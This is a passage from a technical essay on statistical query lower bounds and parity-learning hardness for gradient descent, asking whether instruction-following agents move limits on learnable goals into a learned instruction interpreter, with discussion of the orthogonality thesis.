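# Does learning to follow instructions move the limits on learnable goals to the instruction interpreter?

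## Background: goals, gradient descent and the statistical query barrier

A neural network is a function with a very large number of adjustable numbers, called weights, which training sets from data. Nearly all current AI systems are trained with some version of gradient descent, which starts from random weights and improves them in many small steps. Gradient descent works remarkably well in practice, but it has provable limits. Under fairly general assumptions, it will not find some functions from examples in any feasible amount of time, even though those functions take only one line to write down.

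The proofs come from computational learning theory, which studies what algorithms can learn and how much data and computation they need. They matter for AI agents because an agent's goal has to show up in its behavior, as a function from situations to actions. If training has to find that function, then a proof that it can't suggests that training can't produce an agent with that goal. Agents that follow instructions seem to avoid this problem, since a user can state the goal. It is less clear whether the limits then disappear or move to the agent's learned ability to interpret the statement.

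### Gradient descent as a series of averages

Take a network that has to predict a label y, either +1 or −1, from an input x. A loss function puts a number on each prediction, high for a bad one and low for a good one. For one step of gradient descent, the training program draws a batch of b examples and computes, for every weight w, how fast the loss on each example would change if w rose slightly. It averages these b numbers and moves w a small distance in the direction that lowers the average:

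new w = w − η × (average over the batch of ∂loss/∂w)

The constant η, the learning rate, sets the step size. When the batch is a small random sample of the data, the procedure is called stochastic gradient descent (SGD).

The examples affect this update only through an average. At the current weights, each ∂loss/∂w is a function of x and y, and the step uses an estimate of its mean over the data. This estimate has an error on the order of 1/√b, plus rounding error.

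The statistical query (SQ) model describes a learner that gets nothing except such estimates. Michael Kearns introduced it in the 1990s for another purpose, the design of algorithms that survive mislabeled data. As Reyzin (2020), in *Statistical Queries and Statistical Algorithms*, sets it out, a statistical query is a pair: a function q of an input and its label, and a tolerance τ. The learner sends the pair to an oracle, an idealized source of answers, and the oracle returns some number v with

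|v − E[q(x, y)]| ≤ τ

where E is the average over the whole data distribution. The learner never sees an example. Any v within the tolerance is a legal reply, so a proof about SQ learners has to allow for the least helpful one.

Estimating an average to within a tolerance τ from real data takes about 1/τ² examples, so theorists count an SQ algorithm as efficient only if both the number of queries and 1/τ grow no faster than a polynomial in the input length n. Recent work such as *A Separation Between Distribution-Free SQ Learning and Dimension Complexity* (2026) still uses this convention. Blum, Kalai and Wasserman observed in *Noise-Tolerant Learning, the Parity Problem, and the Statistical Query Model* that many learning algorithms fit the SQ model.

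How hard a class of functions is for an SQ learner depends on how many nearly uncorrelated functions it contains. For functions with values ±1, the correlation of f and g is the average of f(x)·g(x), which is 1 if they always agree and 0 if they agree exactly half the time. The SQ dimension of a class is the largest number d such that the class contains d functions whose pairwise correlations all lie between −1/d and 1/d. Reyzin restates a 1994 theorem that a learner that never uses a tolerance below τ needs at least (dτ² − 1)/2 queries. If d is exponential in n, the learner therefore needs exponentially many queries or exponentially fine tolerances. Results of this form are called SQ lower bounds.

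### Why parity is hard

The standard example is parity. For a subset S of n bit positions, the parity function χ_S is +1 if the input has an even number of 1s in the positions in S, and −1 if the number is odd. There are 2^n such subsets, so there are 2^n parity functions.

Two different parities are uncorrelated when all inputs are equally likely. The product of χ_S and χ_T is the parity of the positions that lie in exactly one of the subsets, because positions in both cancel. Since S and T differ, there is at least one such position, and flipping its bit changes the sign of the product. So the product is +1 on half the inputs and −1 on the other half, and its average is zero. Even if S has thirty positions and T shares twenty-nine of them, χ_T matches χ_S on only half the inputs, no better than chance. A learner who guesses a subset and measures its accuracy therefore gets no hint about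 which positions are right unless the whole guess is right, as Barak, Edelman and colleagues (2022) point out in *Hidden Progress in Deep Learning*. The online essay *the subset parity learning problem much more than you wanted* compares this to a treasure hunt with a device that gives a true "warmer" or "colder" with probability 2^−100 and otherwise picks one at random.

More elaborate queries do not help much either, and Wong's *Statistical Query Framework* gives a short proof. Any query on ±1 labels splits into a part that ignores the label, which carries no information about S, and a part of the form E[φ(x)·y], the correlation of the label with some function φ of the input. The 2^n parities are mutually uncorrelated and together can express every function on n bits, so their squared correlations with φ add up to the average of φ², which is at most 1. So at most 1/τ² parities can have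 a correlation with φ of size τ or more. For every other target, 0 is a legal reply, and the learner learns only that the target is not one of those at most 1/τ² candidates.

With n = 100 and τ = 0.001, one query rules out at most a million of about 1.3 × 10^30 candidates, so a search takes on the order of 10^24 queries. Each additional bit doubles the number of candidates. Abbe, Kamath and colleagues (2021), in *On the Power of Differentiable Learning versus PAC and SQ Learning*, count one query per weight per step when they translate SGD into the SQ model. By that count, a network with a trillion weights makes 10^18 queries in a million steps, about a millionth of the number required for n = 100.

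The difficulty also appears in the gradient itself, without any oracle. In *Failures of Gradient-Based Deep Learning*, Shalev-Shwartz, Shamir and Shammah (2017) held a network's weights fixed and considered its expected gradient under each of the 2^n possible target parities. The gradient carries information about the target only if it differs between targets. They proved that its variance across targets is at most G²/2^n, where G bounds how strongly the network's output responds to its own weights. The bound holds for any architecture, so making the network deeper or wider does not avoid it. They also trained a network with one hidden layer, ten times as wide as the input, on random parities. Accuracy fell as the inputs got longer, and at around 30 bits the network did no better than chance within a reasonable training time. *The informativeness of the gradient revisited* (2025) contains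 a related bound for target classes that are only nearly pairwise independent, so exact orthogonality is not essential.

More familiar classes that contain parities are also hard to learn with statistical queries. A decision tree of modest size can compute the parity of about log n variables, and a finite automaton with 2n + 1 states can compute a parity of n bits. Reyzin uses these facts to derive lower bounds for both classes.

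The barrier is much lower when only a few bits matter. A k-sparse parity is one whose subset has k of the n positions, and for fixed k there are roughly n^k such subsets. Barak and colleagues give a corresponding bound of about n^k queries at a constant noise level, although only about k log n examples are needed to identify the subset. With ten relevant bits among a hundred, n^k is 10^20, but there are 1.7 × 10^13 candidate subsets, so about 44 bits of information identify the right one. With three relevant bits among fifty, n^k is 125,000, and a modern computer can easily handle that many queries.

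Real networks can solve these small cases. Barak and colleagues trained fifteen kinds of network on inputs of 10, 20 and 30 bits with two to four relevant positions. Each configuration reached full accuracy within 100,000 steps in at least a fifth of its random trials at some learning rate. The number of steps grew roughly as n raised to a multiple of k, close to the SQ bound. The error stayed flat for most of training, then dropped suddenly. SGD was making progress during the flat stretch rather than searching blindly. The gradient entries for the relevant bits were slightly larger than the others, and with so few candidates this difference was large enough for SGD to amplify it long before accuracy improved.

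Dense parities have no such trace to amplify. According to *Learning High-Degree Parities* (Abbe, Cornacchia and colleagues, 2025), standard networks learn k-sparse parities from about n^(k−1) examples, but SGD with large batches and limited numerical precision fails from every initialization if the numbers of relevant and irrelevant bits both grow without limit. The condition on irrelevant bits is needed because the difficulty comes from the number of candidate parities, and there are few parities over nearly all the bits, just as there are few sparse ones.

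### Representing, determining and finding

Three questions about a target function are easy to confuse: whether some setting of the weights computes it, whether the examples are enough to identify it, and whether gradient descent gets from the starting weights to ones that compute it. Textbooks call them approximation, generalization and optimization, and *From Approximation to Emergence* (Zhao, 2026) organizes its account of deep learning theory around the distinction between them.

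The network in the 2017 experiment failed to learn some parities, although it was wide enough to represent every parity on its inputs. In general, a network of size about T² can represent any function on bits that a computer can evaluate in time T. *Poly-time universality and limitations of deep learning* (Abbe and Sandon, 2020) starts from this fact.

Slightly more than n random noiseless examples almost always determine S, and linear algebra then recovers it quickly, so the data are no obstacle either. The Vapnik–Chervonenkis (VC) dimension, a standard measure of how many examples a class requires, is n for parities on n bits, while the SQ dimension is 2^n. A learner that relies on averages therefore cannot find S efficiently, even when it has enough examples to determine it.

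The remaining step is finding the right weights, and this is where gradient descent fails. The popular argument that networks can learn anything because they can represent anything leaves out this step. Abbe, Kamath and colleagues explain that if gradient descent always found the best-fitting weights, it could learn every function computable in polynomial time, which no efficient algorithm can do under mild cryptographic assumptions. *Superpolynomial Lower Bounds for Learning One-Layer Neural Networks using Gradient Descent* (Goel, Gollakota and colleagues, 2020) shows that gradient descent on the squared loss cannot reach a small test error in polynomial time even when the targets are themselves one-layer neural networks and the inputs come from a Gaussian distribution.

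### How far the barrier holds for ordinary training

SQ lower bounds apply to SQ learners, and SGD is not quite one, because with a batch size of one each update uses a single example in full detail instead of an average over many. Abbe and Sandon use this to construct, in polynomial time and without knowledge of the target, a network whose starting weights make it emulate an arbitrary learning algorithm, with the SGD updates feeding it the data. Trained on single examples, the network can learn anything that any polynomial-time algorithm can learn from examples, including parities. The result still holds with a little noise. Gradient descent on the full average does not have this power. With noise of variance as small as 2^(−n/10) on the weights, a polynomial-size network fails on parity for up to 2^(n/10) steps, because averaging has already mixed the examples together.

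Abbe, Kamath and colleagues show that whether SGD can go beyond SQ learning depends on the batch size b and the rounding error ρ of the gradient. If bρ is below 1/8, some network trained by SGD can match any algorithm that learns from samples. If bρ² is larger than a logarithmic factor, SGD can learn only what an SQ learner can. With gradients accurate to three decimal places, the first case covers batches under 125 and the second covers batches well beyond a million. What happens between these sizes is unsettled. The first result guarantees only that a suitable network exists, and a network like Abbe and Sandon's has to be designed deliberately.

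*Limitations of SGD for Multi-Index Models Beyond Statistical Queries* (Barzilai and Shamir, 2026) calls the formal link between ordinary networks and the SQ model tenuous. SQ proofs let an adversary choose the error in each reply. In real SGD, the error is the difference between the gradient on a few examples and the gradient on the whole distribution. It averages to zero, depends on the data, and changes as training proceeds. A worst-case assumption can therefore greatly overstate the difficulty of learning. In one of the paper's examples, the functions to be learned each copy one of d input bits. A natural SQ bound for vector-valued queries predicts complexity polynomial in d, but SGD on a simple two-layer network identifies the right bit in about log d steps.

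In place of an SQ bound, they prove a result about unmodified SGD with one example per step. The target is a rapidly oscillating function, the sine of u·x for an unknown direction u of length √d, which is a continuous analogue of parity. The learner is a two-layer network of at most polynomial width, with Gaussian inputs, a small learning rate and a loss that rewards correlation with the target. With high probability, the loss stays exponentially close to its starting value for exp(d^(1/3)) steps. The true gradient is so weak compared with the sampling noise that the weights drift like a random walk and do not line up with u. This holds even if the network's own units are sines, so that each one has exactly the form of the target. Abbe and Sandon's network also uses batch size one and succeeds, but the theorem does not cover it because the proof needs well-behaved gradients, and the relevant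 measure of gradient behavior goes to infinity in that construction.

The case that ordinary training cannot find dense parities is strong, but it combines theorems for large batches or noisy gradients, a theorem for plain SGD on a closely related problem, and consistent failure in experiments. No theorem extends SQ bounds to every natural training method. I think the argument about goals can still rely on the practical conclusion, as long as it is limited to typical networks and typical starting weights.

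### The orthogonality thesis

The orthogonality thesis is the standard statement of how intelligence and goals relate. Yudkowsky's *Orthogonality Thesis* formulates it as the claim that arbitrarily intelligent agents can exist with any kind of goal. The usual example is an agent that wants only paperclips. If a rich alien paid people a fortune for every paperclip, they would have no special trouble working out how to make a great many. An agent could reason the same way without being paid, because it wants paperclips.

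The strong form of the thesis adds that such an agent involves no difficulty beyond that of working out which actions would achieve its goal. Some goals are computationally intractable for any agent, such as Yudkowsky's example of making a cryptographic hash of the state of the universe come out as zero as often as possible.

Parity seems to contradict this. Suppose an agent faces a hundred lights that go on and off at random, outside its control. It should press the left button when an even number of a particular thirty lights are lit, and the right button otherwise. Anyone who knows which thirty matter can do this by counting, so the goal is easy to pursue. Now suppose that nobody tells the agent which thirty matter, and gradient descent has to shape its behavior using only whether each press was right or wrong. There are about 2.9 × 10^25 ways to choose thirty lights from a hundred. The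 corresponding parities are mutually uncorrelated, and the expected gradient is almost the same for all of them, so training does not produce an agent that pursues the goal.

This does not refute the thesis. Yudkowsky says explicitly that the thesis concerns the whole space of possible designs, not that every architecture or every way of building agents suits every goal. A programmer could write the light-counting agent in a few minutes, or set a network's weights by hand to do the same thing. The hardness results instead cast doubt on the claim that gradient descent can train an agent to pursue any tractable goal. That claim also matters, because developers obtain their agents by training. Yudkowsky reports a similar doubt from Paul Christiano, that perhaps only some tractable goals can remain stable in powerful AI systems, for instance because only direct functions of sensory data allow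 adequate supervision. Christiano did not think this was the most likely possibility, and it does not rest on SQ bounds.

Even as an objection to the claim about training, the example depends heavily on secrecy, because the thirty lights are an unstated rule that the learner has to infer. SQ bounds measure how hard it is to tell many candidates apart, and a class with a single known member has an SQ dimension of 1. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues note that an appropriate recurrent network can learn the parity of all the bits, which is fixed in advance.

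Even a single fixed parity can be hard to learn. Abbe and Sandon explain that if the random starting weights treat all input positions alike, a network that fails on a randomly chosen subset also fails on any typical fixed subset of that size. Choosing the thirty lights beforehand therefore does not help unless information about the choice reaches the learner. That information can come from the architecture, the starting weights, training data that include easier cases, or the input itself, as when a prompt lists the thirty lights.

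## The argument: one learned map in place of many learned goals

Suppose the prompt does list the thirty lights. Training then has to produce a network that can read any such list and count the lights on it, instead of a network that computes one secret parity. Nobody has to retrain the list-reading network when the list changes.

An ordinary network learns a function of the situation alone. An agent that follows instructions has a second input, a goal description d, which is a finite text in natural language or code that states what to achieve or compute. The instruction interpreter is the single learned map I(d, x) that takes a description d and a situation x and returns behavior. If f_d is the function that d specifies, a perfect interpreter satisfies

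I(d, x) = f_d(x)

for every description it covers and every situation. In the example, x is the current pattern of a hundred lights, d is the text that lists the thirty and assigns a button to an even count, and I(d, x) is a button press. Training sets the weights of I once. A user who wants a different goal changes d and leaves the weights alone.

### The premises

The argument that instruction following gets around the SQ barrier runs as follows.

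1. SQ lower bounds concern a learner that has to find an unknown member of a large class of functions.
2. A goal description names the member, so an agent that receives one has nothing to find.
3. One map I(d, x) can therefore serve every goal that has a description.
4. If a goal calls for a computation that is too hard for the network, the agent can write it as code and run it.
5. The only question left about learnability is whether training can produce I, and for which descriptions d.

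No published work seems to make this whole argument about goals, though most of its parts are in print. *The subset parity learning problem*, the essay with the treasure hunt, comes closest. It points out that the impossibility result "does not imply any limitation on the mathematical ability of" large language models. A model that has read many mathematical texts might work out a hidden subset by reasoning about the examples, without any gradient updates on them. But the essay is about what a model can compute and does not discuss what goals a model can have.

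The first premise follows from how the theorems are set up. For example, *Provable limitations of deep learning* (2018) states its failure results for a probability distribution over target functions, not for a single target. A calculation in *LLM Priors for ERM over Programs*, by Singhal, Mishra and colleagues (2026), shows how the lower bound depends on the number of candidates. Two parities drawn at random, with repeats allowed, from any set of m parities have an average correlation of exactly 1/m. The lower bound is strong only when this correlation is close to zero, so m must be large.

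### Naming a parity and finding one

Take a parity on 10 of 100 bits. There are 100 choices for the first position, 99 for the second and so on down to 91, which gives about 6.3 × 10^19 ordered lists. Each subset appears in 10! = 3,628,800 different orders, so the number of subsets is

N = 6.3 × 10^19 / 3,628,800 ≈ 1.7 × 10^13

A string of L bits can single out one of 2^L candidates, so naming one of N takes log₂ N bits, here about 44. Listing the ten positions takes about 66 bits, or 6.6 each, because about 22 bits go to recording their order, which doesn't matter. An English sentence containing the list takes several hundred bits as stored text, which is still very little to read.

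In principle, about the same number of examples would be enough to identify the subset. A wrong candidate agrees with a random labeled example half the time, so each example eliminates about half of the remaining wrong candidates. After 44 examples, about one wrong candidate is left on average. After 54, the chance that any is left is at most about one in a thousand.

Gradient descent needs far more examples. Singhal and colleagues prove a bound for a simple form of SGD that updates one weight at a time and rounds each example's derivative to b bits. This algorithm needs on the order of √N / 2^b fresh examples to reach an error of at most 1/4 on every possible target, with probability at least 5/6.

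The square root arises because extra examples allow both more queries and greater precision per query. Let q be the number of examples and let t = q · 2^b. Up to constants, the q rounded derivatives are no more useful than t statistical queries, each about as precise as an average over t examples. At that tolerance, about 1/√t, one query can rule out at most about t parities, so t queries can rule out at most about t². The learner has to rule out most of the N candidates, so t² must be at least of order N, and q · 2^b must be at least of order √N.

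For N = 1.7 × 10^13, the square root is about 4.2 million, or about 2^22. The exponent 22 is half the length of the shortest possible description, which is 44 bits, so every two bits added to that description double the required number of examples. The table leaves out the constant and the factor 2^b.

| Relevant bits out of 100 | Candidates N | Bits to name one | √N |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1.6 × 10^5 | 17 | 400 |
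| 10 | 1.7 × 10^13 | 44 | 4.2 million |
| 30 | 2.9 × 10^25 | 85 | 5.4 trillion |
| 50 | 1.0 × 10^29 | 96 | 320 trillion |

Four million examples is not many by current standards, and the bound falls quickly as numerical precision increases. It drops to about 16,000 examples at 8 bits per derivative and about 64 at 16 bits. With thirty relevant lights, the bound at 16 bits is still about 80 million examples.

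Real networks do much worse than the bound requires. Singhal and colleagues trained a language model with 75 million weights from scratch on 100,000 examples of a random ten-bit parity. With 100-bit inputs, it fit the training examples perfectly but got only 50.7% of new ones right. With 20-bit inputs, there are only 184,756 candidate parities, so √N is 430. The model saw more than two hundred times √N examples, but its test accuracy was only 53.9%.

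According to *Matching the Statistical Query Lower Bound for k-Sparse Parity Problems* (2024), learners that use only correlations with the label need about n^(k−1) examples to find a parity of k bits out of n, and a version of SGD that uses only the signs of the gradient entries matches this bound. For 10 bits out of 100, that is on the order of 10^18 examples, so the figure of 4 million is a conservative estimate of what it takes to find the parity.

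However, the 44 bits pick out a parity only for a reader who knows the code, meaning which number stands for which subset, or what the words in the sentence mean. To a network that has not learned the code, a description is just more input bits. The argument therefore assumes that I already contains the code, and the training needed to learn it counts as part of training I.

### One network for every description

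The third premise requires a network of fixed size that can carry out any task someone describes to it. Qiu, Xu and colleagues (2024) prove in *Ask, and it shall be given* that a Transformer, the type of network behind most large language models, can meet this requirement. Earlier proofs about what Transformers can compute used a different network for each task. Qiu and colleagues construct a single network and show that for every computable function φ there is a finite prompt, which serves as d, with which this network computes φ(x) for every input x.

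Each prompt is a program for a simple machine with two tapes of 0s and 1s. Each instruction makes the machine move along a tape, write a bit, jump to another instruction depending on the current bit, or halt. The network writes out the program's run step by step, using a vocabulary of 23 symbols, and at each step it reconstructs the machine's state from what it has written so far. If a Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer, needs t steps to compute a function, the network needs at most about t log t steps. The network is finite, so it cannot have memorized the answers for infinitely many computable functions, and a finite prompt cannot contain a function's answers for infinitely many inputs.

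This proves that some setting of the weights represents I for descriptions written in that machine's code, but not that training finds such a setting, since Qiu and colleagues set the weights by hand and assume exact arithmetic.

Lewandowski, Machado and Schuurmans (2026), in *Universal computation is intrinsic to language model decoding*, obtain a similar result for networks that nobody designed for the purpose. They use a Lag system, a simple scheme that rewrites a string step by step. At each step, it reads the first two symbols, looks up a rule, adds one or two symbols at the end and moves forward by one symbol. One Lag system with 1,857 rules can simulate any computer program. Lewandowski and colleagues found a prompt with which a publicly available Llama 4 model applies all 1,857 rules correctly. The model can therefore execute any algorithm when it is run in a loop on a string that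 can grow without limit.

They then did the same with networks whose weights were still random. They trained a separate encoder and decoder to translate the Lag system's symbols into inputs that make the random network produce the right outputs. Training a language model therefore does not create its ability to run arbitrary programs. According to Lewandowski and colleagues, it improves "programmability", the ease of finding a prompt that produces the computation someone wants.

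This makes the third premise easy to satisfy and not very informative on its own. Even an untrained network can serve every computable goal if the descriptions can be in any code. But a user can't give a goal to a network that responds only to an encoder's output. Even for the Llama model, the prompt came from an automated trial-and-error search with feedback on the rules the model had got wrong. The premise is useful in practice only for descriptions that people or other programs can write.

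The restriction to goals with a description also needs care. Armstrong, in *General Purpose Intelligence*, defends a version of the orthogonality thesis that excludes goals too complex for an agent to handle. An agent whose goal took five planets' worth of material to describe could not function. A LessWrong reader, commenting on a draft of the paper, adds that if a goal is any preference order over states of the world, there are uncountably many goals. A language has only countably many sentences, so almost all of those goals have no description.

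Trained networks have the same limit as instructions. A network with a trillion weights of 16 bits each has at most 2^(1.6 × 10^13) possible settings, and the file that stores its weights is a finite description of the function it computes. The restrictions that matter are the length of the description and whether anyone is able to write it.

### The alien who pays for paperclips

The philosophical version of the argument is older than instruction-following language models. In Yudkowsky's example, an alien offers to pay people for paperclips. Anyone who accepts has to work out how many paperclips a plan would produce and how to search for a plan that produces many. These are questions of fact, and their answers do not depend on whether the person cares about paperclips. People could also keep eating, plan ahead and do research because they would see that this leads to more paperclips.

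Yudkowsky concludes that an agent that wants an outcome for its own sake can be at least as good at bringing it about as someone who does it for pay. The skill needed to serve the goal exists before the goal does. The alien's offer likewise works as a goal description. People responded to it by understanding a sentence and applying abilities they already had, without having to be trained on paperclips one reward at a time.

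Armstrong turns this into designs for an agent. One is modeled on employment, in which people fill in forms, walk dogs and solve equations for money, whatever their own final goals are. A single program could contain an employer part that measures progress toward a goal and rewards an employee part for it. The employer part would not need to be intelligent, as long as it could tell whether the goal was being met. Another design starts with an oracle, a system that accurately predicts the consequences of actions. An agent with any goal could use these predictions to choose the action that best serves its goal. Both designs reuse the same general ability for different goals, as I does.

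In these arguments, the agent already has the goal in a usable form. The paid worker has heard the offer and understands the word "paperclip". An alien's offer to pay for correct button presses would be much less useful if the alien did not say which lights counted. The examples support the claim that an agent can act competently on a description it understands, but they don't show how a network comes to understand descriptions.

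Armstrong also lists what someone who denies the orthogonality thesis would have to accept. If no efficient agent with some goal G could exist, then no pattern of reinforcement learning (training by reward) could produce one. The converse does not hold, as the secret parity illustrates. Failure to train that goal into a network by rewarding correct presses does not show that training cannot produce an agent with the goal, let alone that no such agent could exist, because developers could train an interpreter and then give it the list.

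### A cost for each goal or a cost paid once

To say that instruction following relocates the barrier is to make a claim about costs. Let C(f) be the cost of training a network from scratch on a goal f, using only examples of correct behavior. For m goals, developers pay

C(f₁) + C(f₂) + … + C(f_m)

With an interpreter, they pay

C(I) + |d₁| + |d₂| + … + |d_m|

where C(I) is the cost of training the interpreter and |d| is the length of a description. For a thousand different parities on 10 of 100 bits, the square-root estimate puts the first sum at about 4 billion examples. The descriptions in the second sum come to 44,000 bits, less than 6 kilobytes. C(I) is unknown, but it appears only once, however many goals the developers add.

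This claim is weaker than saying the barrier disappears, because C(I) could be too large for anyone to learn I in practice. The barrier would then have moved without getting lower. The lower bounds for individual parities do not determine how large C(I) is, because they apply to an unknown member of a class, while I is one fixed function of d and x together. But some fixed parities are as hard to learn as random ones, so being fixed does not make I easy to learn.

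Moving the limits to the interpreter also leaves two requirements in place. Someone still has to know the goal well enough to write the description d, and the agent still has to compute f_d(x), or find actions that achieve the goal, every time it acts. For example, the goal about the hash of the universe remains infeasible even with a perfect description.

The fourth premise is about computations, such as parity, that are feasible for a computer but awkward for a network. Qiu and colleagues note that Transformers cannot compute parity for inputs of every length unless they write out intermediate steps. An interpreter that had to answer immediately could therefore read the list of lights correctly and still press the wrong button. If the agent can run code, the network only has to turn d into a program p and pass it the right input x, and the computer works out p(x). The network then has less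 to learn, since a program that counts the listed lights is a few lines long whatever the list contains.

If all this works, it would bear on the claim that at least one practical way of developing advanced agents leaves the developers free to choose the goal. Yudkowsky treats this claim as a refinement of the orthogonality thesis. Training an instruction interpreter may be one such method, if following an instruction amounts to having the goal it specifies.

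### Where the argument could fail

The premises leave several questions open:

- Can gradient descent learn I from descriptions, situations and correct final answers? Even for the lights, I has to compute the parity of whichever positions d lists.
- If final answers are not enough, would it help to show the network the intermediate steps, and who would supply them?
- Which descriptions does a trained interpreter act on correctly, and does this extend to ones that are longer or of a different kind than those in training?
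- How much of a hard computation does running code take off the network, if the network still has to write the right program and give it the right inputs?
- What happens if a goal shows up only in examples or rewards, and nobody can write the description?
- Does an agent that acts on a description hold the goal, or does it pursue the goal only while the prompt states it?

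## When the interpreter itself is hard to learn

SQ lower bounds alone do not settle whether gradient descent can learn I, because I is a single fixed function. An algorithm can trivially learn any fixed function by ignoring the data and returning that function, as Shoshani and Shamir (2025) point out in *Hardness of Learning Fixed Parities with Neural Networks*. Yet in practice standard networks fail to learn some fixed functions, such as the parity of all n bits. A proof that explains such a failure has to refer to a particular kind of network and its initial weights.

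### The distance between the starting network and the target

Shoshani and Shamir give such a proof for networks with one hidden layer of ReLU units. A ReLU unit outputs a weighted sum of its inputs if the sum is positive, and zero otherwise. A network with n + 1 of these units can compute the parity of all n bits. Training starts from random Gaussian weights and follows the exact average gradient plus a little random noise. With high probability, the network's correlation with the parity stays exponentially close to zero unless the number of steps or some other parameter, such as the network's width, is exponential in n. The same holds for any other fixed parity, with the number of relevant bits in place of n.

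The reason is that the gradient contains almost no signal. The gradient for a hidden unit depends on how strongly the parity correlates with whether the unit is on or off. For random weights and n bits, the mean squared correlation is less than 6e^(−n/4), which is below 10^−10 when n = 100. The noise then moves the weights at random.

This kind of difficulty can arise without bad local minima. *Benign Loss Landscapes Can Coexist with Worst-Case Hardness* (2026) considers a model built as a tree of small tables of numbers, in which no spurious local minima of minimum norm obstruct learning the full parity. Even from a point where the model has half learned the parity, some path leads downhill, but every such path has order at least n/2, so the loss is almost flat there.

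Abbe, Cornacchia and colleagues (2022), in *An initial alignment between neural network and target is needed*, introduce a measure that applies to other functions as well. The initial alignment (INAL) of a target f with a network is

INAL = max over units v of E_weights[ (E_x[f(x)·v(x)])² ]

where v(x) is the output of unit v on input x before training. The inner average is the unit's correlation with the target, and the outer average runs over the random starting weights. If the result is large for some unit, the untrained network already contains a trace of the target that gradient descent can amplify.

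Their theorem concerns functions that take n bits, with all inputs equally likely, and output ±1. Suppose the initial alignment of such a function with a single random ReLU unit is negligible, meaning that it shrinks faster than 1/n^c for every constant c. The function is then padded with irrelevant input bits until it has n^(1+ε) bits in total, for any ε > 0. In a fully connected network, each unit receives input from every unit in the layer below. If such a network has polynomial size and its starting weights are drawn independently from one distribution, then after polynomially many steps of noisy gradient descent it does no noticeably better than chance on the padded function.

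The proof extends Abbe and Sandon's argument about typical fixed parities to other functions. Because the untrained network treats all input positions alike, it can learn f only if it can learn every reordering of f equally well. When the initial alignment is negligible, the reordered versions of the padded function are nearly uncorrelated on average, so the usual lower bound applies to them. Reordering leaves the parity of all the bits unchanged, so this argument does not work for that function, and Shoshani and Shamir needed a different proof.

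The measure also roughly indicates how difficult a function is to learn when learning it is possible. Abbe and colleagues trained a two-layer network with 100 input bits on a majority vote, a parity of three bits and a "staircase" function that combines parities of one to nine bits. The three-bit parity and the staircase had about a twentieth of the majority vote's initial alignment, and the network did not reach good accuracy on either within 100 passes of training.

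### An interpreter for lists of lights

An interpreter for the hundred lights is a function of 2n bits. The description s has one bit per light, which is 1 if the light is on the list. The situation x also has one bit per light, which is 1 if the light is lit. The interpreter returns

I(s, x) = (−1)^(s₁x₁ + s₂x₂ + … + sₙxₙ)

The sum is the number of lights that are both listed and lit, so the output is +1 if that number is even and −1 if it is odd. This function is the inner product of s and x modulo 2, written with values ±1.

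Malach and Shalev-Shwartz (2020), in *When Hardness of Approximation Meets Hardness of Learning*, study the same map as a function of a parity's description s and its input x. They prove that a network with one hidden layer, polynomial size and polynomially bounded weights cannot even approximate this map, although such a network can compute each individual parity. Each hidden unit applies a nonlinearity to w·x + v·s. For a given description, v·s is a constant, so the description can only shift the units' thresholds. The output is therefore a weighted sum of functions of x from a limited set, and such sums cannot approximate most of the 2^n uncorrelated parities.

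A second hidden layer removes this obstacle. The first layer can compute whether each light is both listed and lit, and the second can count the lights that are. So an interpreter may need a deeper network than any of the goals it handles, but here the difference is only one layer.

Learning the map is much harder than representing it. The Fourier coefficients of a function on bits are its correlations with the parities of its input bits. *Quasi-Random Influences of Boolean Functions* (Chung and Sieger, 2022) gives a short proof that the inner product's coefficients all have the same size. Let B be the set of lights in any chosen parity. For a given description s, the interpreter computes the parity of the listed lights, which is uncorrelated with the parity over B unless the list is exactly B. A random list equals B with probability 2^(−n). Any bits of s in the chosen parity affect only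 the coefficient's sign. So each of the 4^n coefficients is 2^(−n) or −2^(−n).

The initial alignment follows from this. Abbe and colleagues prove that for a single random unit, INAL is a sum over all parities, in which each term is the target's squared Fourier coefficient times the initial alignment of that parity. For the inner product, every squared coefficient is 4^(−n). The alignments of all the parities add up to the unit's average squared output, which is about 1/2 for a ReLU unit with their normalized starting weights. The result is

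INAL ≈ 4^(−n) / 2

For a hundred lights, that is about 3 × 10^−61, and detecting the corresponding correlation would take on the order of 10^60 examples.

Abbe and colleagues do not apply their theorem to an instruction interpreter, and applying it to one here is an illustration. The inner product meets the theorem's conditions on the target because its values are ±1 and all its inputs are equally likely if separate fair coin flips decide whether each light is listed and whether it is lit. The theorem also requires a fully connected network with independent random starting weights. However, it proves hardness only for the padded version of the target, which has irrelevant inputs added.

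*On the non-universality of deep learning* (Abbe and Boix-Adserà, 2022) makes the padding unnecessary. It covers fully connected networks on d input bits whose initial weights are independent and symmetrically distributed. Efficient training of these networks by noisy gradient descent can noticeably beat chance only if the target has a non-negligible correlation with a parity of very few bits or of nearly all d bits. The inner product has negligible correlation with every parity, so this training can't noticeably beat chance on it. The paper also shows that the same functions meet this condition whether the network has two layers or more. The extra layer that lets a network represent the interpreter therefore doesn't help gradient descent find it.

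The untrained network has 200 inputs and no information about which list bit belongs to which light. There are roughly 10^187 ways to divide 200 inputs into pairs, and each defines its own inner product. Two of these functions chosen at random typically have a correlation of about 2^(−97). A user can state which lights count, but the network isn't given the rule for reading the list, so the interpreter is itself an unstated target.

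These theorems concern noisy gradient descent, which resembles training with large batches. For SGD with one fresh example per step, Abbe and Boix-Adserà prove that a fully connected network with Gaussian starting weights cannot learn another fixed counting function, the sum of the inputs modulo 8, from noisy labels. Their proof relies on the standard cryptographic assumption that no efficient algorithm can learn parities from noisy examples. None of these results covers a network that starts from pretrained weights, because earlier training may already have taught it which inputs belong together.

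The choice of training descriptions also matters a great deal. If all lists are equally likely, a typical one contains about fifty lights, and a list with only one light turns up about once in 10^28 examples. If each light is instead included with probability 1/100, then 37% of the lists contain exactly one light, and for those, the correct output is just whether that light is lit.

These short lists reveal which light each list bit refers to. The average of s_j · (−1)^(x_i) · I(s, x), which compares light i with the output whenever list bit j is on, is about 0.0037 if i = j and zero otherwise. With about 100,000 examples, a learner can estimate all 10,000 such averages well enough to match every list bit with its light, and it can then handle lists of any length. This calculation shows that the relevant averages are now large enough to measure, but it does not prove that a particular network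 would learn the interpreter.

### Composition with an unknown vocabulary

The list of lights needs no words, but for a description in natural language, the network also has to learn what the words mean and how to combine them. *Deep sequence models tend to memorize geometrically; it is unclear why* (2025) cites many experiments in which gradient-based training failed to learn composed functions end to end. It also notes that the hardness of the full parity carries over, by a reduction, to composing functions given in the context.

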